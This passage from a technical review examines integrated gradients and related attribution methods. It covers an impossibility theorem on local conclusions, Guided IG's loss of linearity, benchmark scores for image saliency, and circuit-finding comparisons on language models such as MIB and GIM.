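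Their version of linearity applies to models that are sums of functions of one feature each, and requires each feature's attribution to depend only on that feature's function. Completeness, linearity and dummy together imply this property, and IG and the baseline Shapley value satisfy all three, so the theorem covers both methods. The theorem requires the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, as a black image usually does. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

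Three functions of a single feature, with baseline 0 and input 1, show why the theorem is true.

| Function | Attribution | Effect of raising $x$ slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $1$ | output rises |
| $\min(3x,\,2-x)$ | $1$ | output falls |
| $\max(x,\,2-4x)$ | $-1$ | output rises |

Completeness alone determines these attributions. The first two functions get the same attribution, but raising the feature has opposite effects on them. The first and third are identical near the input but get attributions with opposite signs. Richer functions of this kind can combine any attribution with any behaviour near the input.

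People draw the conclusions that this theorem gives reason to doubt. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took near-zero Shapley values to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

The plain gradient violates completeness, but it can reliably detect whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in the input. Completeness is a disadvantage for this question because it makes the attribution depend on the model's output at a distant baseline.

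### How far the impossibility result reaches

The theorem covers only the worst case, so a method could still work for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore added a result about averages. They considered the models $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and stated that the attribution has the opposite sign to the local slope in 25 to 50% of cases. Their condition on the baseline is too loose for this to hold in general. With $n=2$ and a single baseline of 0.8, which meets the condition, the sign is wrong in only about 2% of cases. With a baseline of zero, it is wrong in about 15% of cases for $n=2$ and 30% for $n=10$. The error does occur in these simple models, but how often depends heavily on the baseline.

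They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, computed attributions for 20 test examples, and compared the user's conclusions with what happened when they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. On some tabular datasets, the gradient and two other local methods did much better. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

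A defender of IG can fairly reply that these questions are local, whereas IG accounts for the whole change from the baseline, such as a score's rise from 0 to 1. But if the choice of method depends on the question, the axioms don't make IG the right method in general. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

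*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism. It calls an explanation informative if the explanation reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be, where complexity is how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. By this standard, the gradient at one point is not informative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is not informative about decision trees. Both become informative for simple enough models, such as functions with small gradients and little curvature, or shallow trees.

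The reasoning of Günther and colleagues extends to IG when there are at least two features, although they did not analyse IG, which uses gradients along a whole line. Even if we knew the model's output and gradient at every point on the line between baseline and input, a bounded differentiable function matching them could still take any allowed values at a finite set of points off the line. Randomly drawn data points almost never fall on the line, so the attributions leave the complexity unchanged. Reducing the complexity is a demanding standard, since an explanation of one prediction need not reveal how the model treats everyone else. Still, the result means that an auditor can't use IG for a single applicant to check the model's general behaviour.

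*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two features that are strongly correlated in the data and have the same effect. For any model in which one feature ranks higher, there is an equally accurate model in which the other does. In the paper's simulations, the rankings from two versions of SHAP flipped about half the time. This is a problem for anyone who uses attributions to learn about the data, but IG may still describe each model correctly.

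*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead proposes that attributions should predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and that the interventions should be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. According to the paper, gradient methods fail the first requirement and perturbation methods fail the second. Both objections can apply to IG, because it uses gradients at inputs that may not resemble the training data.

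### Guided integrated gradients

If the axioms are negotiable, we can ask what we would gain by giving some of them up. On photographs, IG often gives large attributions to scattered pixels outside the object. *Guided Integrated Gradients* traces part of this noise to places on the straight line from the baseline to the input where irrelevant pixels have steep gradients. Its method starts at the baseline and computes the gradient at each step. Of the pixels that have not yet reached their input values, it moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute partial derivatives, so pixels with steep gradients move later.

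Each pixel moves only toward its final value, so the path is monotone, and completeness, dummy and NDP still hold. But linearity can fail badly. For $x_1x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the two derivatives stay equal, so the features move together and get $(0.5,0.5)$. Adding $0.01x_1$ to the model makes the derivative for $x_1$ slightly larger at the start, so $x_2$ moves all the way first and the attributions become $(1.01,0)$. Adding $0.01x_2$ instead gives $(0,1.01)$. Linearity would require $(0.51,0.5)$ and $(0.5,0.51)$.

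Affine scale invariance also fails, because changing a feature's unit changes the size of its derivative and therefore the order in which the features move, though this hardly matters for pixels.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* argues that its method does not contradict the uniqueness of IG, because IG uses one path that preserves symmetry for all functions, whereas in practice we always explain one given function. This defence is reasonable for a single image and a single network, but less reassuring for a team comparing two versions of a model, since a negligible difference between the versions could reverse the explanation.

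The table shows how well several methods matched the annotators' regions when the baseline was black. The tests used 3,965 ImageNet photographs, 5,000 from Open Images and 165 retinal images. "Anchors" are points where the guided path must return to the straight line. Grad-CAM combines the gradients and activations of an internal layer of the network.

| Method | ImageNet (Inception network) | Open Images | Retinal images |
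|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG with 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

Guided IG improves on IG for photographs, but on retinal images it does so only with anchors. These scores are weak evidence of how well a method explains the network, because a method scores well by finding the visible object, whether or not the network relied on it. The edge detector ignores the network, yet it beats IG on Open Images and beats Guided IG without anchors on retinal images.

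A second test needs no human annotations. It reveals only the highlighted regions and measures the network's confidence. For the same ImageNet network, IG scored 0.499, Guided IG with 40 anchors 0.551 and Grad-CAM 0.739. Grad-CAM did best here even though its results depend on a network's internal layers, not just on the function the network computes.

### Tests on language models

Researchers who study language models often look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, uses four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each method scores every connection in the network. The benchmark then keeps the top-scoring connections and replaces the activations on the rest with activations from an altered prompt. It repeats this for circuits of different sizes and averages the gap between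 the circuit's performance and the full model's, so 0 is the best score.

The simplest method, attribution patching, multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient at one point. Two other versions average the gradient over five points, as in IG. The first interpolates the network's inputs, and the second interpolates the activations. Only the second follows a straight line between activations, as the uniqueness theorems require.

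| Case | Attribution patching | IG, inputs | IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names, Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Mean of all 11 cases | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 |

*MIB* concludes that IG with interpolated inputs performs best on average, both on the measure in the table and on a second one. Its lead in the table comes from the first row alone. Without that row, attribution patching averages 0.068 and IG with interpolated inputs averages 0.073. The version of IG closest to the theorems has the worst mean of the three methods.

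Measuring the exact effect of replacing each connection did not guarantee success either. On the task of choosing between names, this method scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. *MIB* suggests two possible reasons. The method is slow, so it was run on fewer examples, and the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

Edin and colleagues designed GIM to address the second problem. Suppose a language model divides its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information. Reducing the attention score of either one shifts the weight to the other, so the output does not change and the gradient is zero. GIM changes how gradients pass through the attention layers to approximate the effect of lowering both scores together. IG already handles the simplest version of this case. If the information has value 1 at these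 two positions and 0 at a third, and all three scores are equal at the baseline, the output rises from $\tfrac23$ at the baseline to nearly 1 at the input. Completeness and symmetry then give each of the two scores about $\tfrac16$.

Still, Edin and colleagues report that GIM outperforms the earlier methods on *MIB*, including those based on IG. They also report that it attributes outputs to words better than existing gradient-based methods in tests with seven language models and six datasets. GIM's rules apply to particular kinds of layers, so it violates implementation invariance, the axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

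LRP itself also did well in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which tested attribution methods on networks trained on data from individual cells by altering the input features in order of attribution and measuring the response. LRP was the most faithful method for every architecture, while IG's scores varied widely (1.160, 0.068 and −1.576, where higher is better). The comparison may favour LRP somewhat, because the researchers used the same test to choose its rules for each architecture.

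Satisfying the axioms did not predict performance in these comparisons. Grad-CAM, GIM and LRP all depend on how a network is built, and each beat IG in at least one comparison. But the rankings also depend on the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that some measures favour explanations that pick out just enough words to produce the output, while others favour explanations that cover everything that matters. A method can also score better just by spreading its attributions differently, so the paper adjusts them to make each method keep the same expected amount of the input.

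*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying language models, recommends treating attribution rankings as proposals and confirming the most promising ones by intervening in the network. For that purpose, speed matters more than uniqueness, and IG can be fast. According to the discussion below Apollo Research's post, intervening separately on every pair of activations between two layers of 1,000 takes a million runs of the network. IG with 20 steps needs about 20,000 forward and backward passes.
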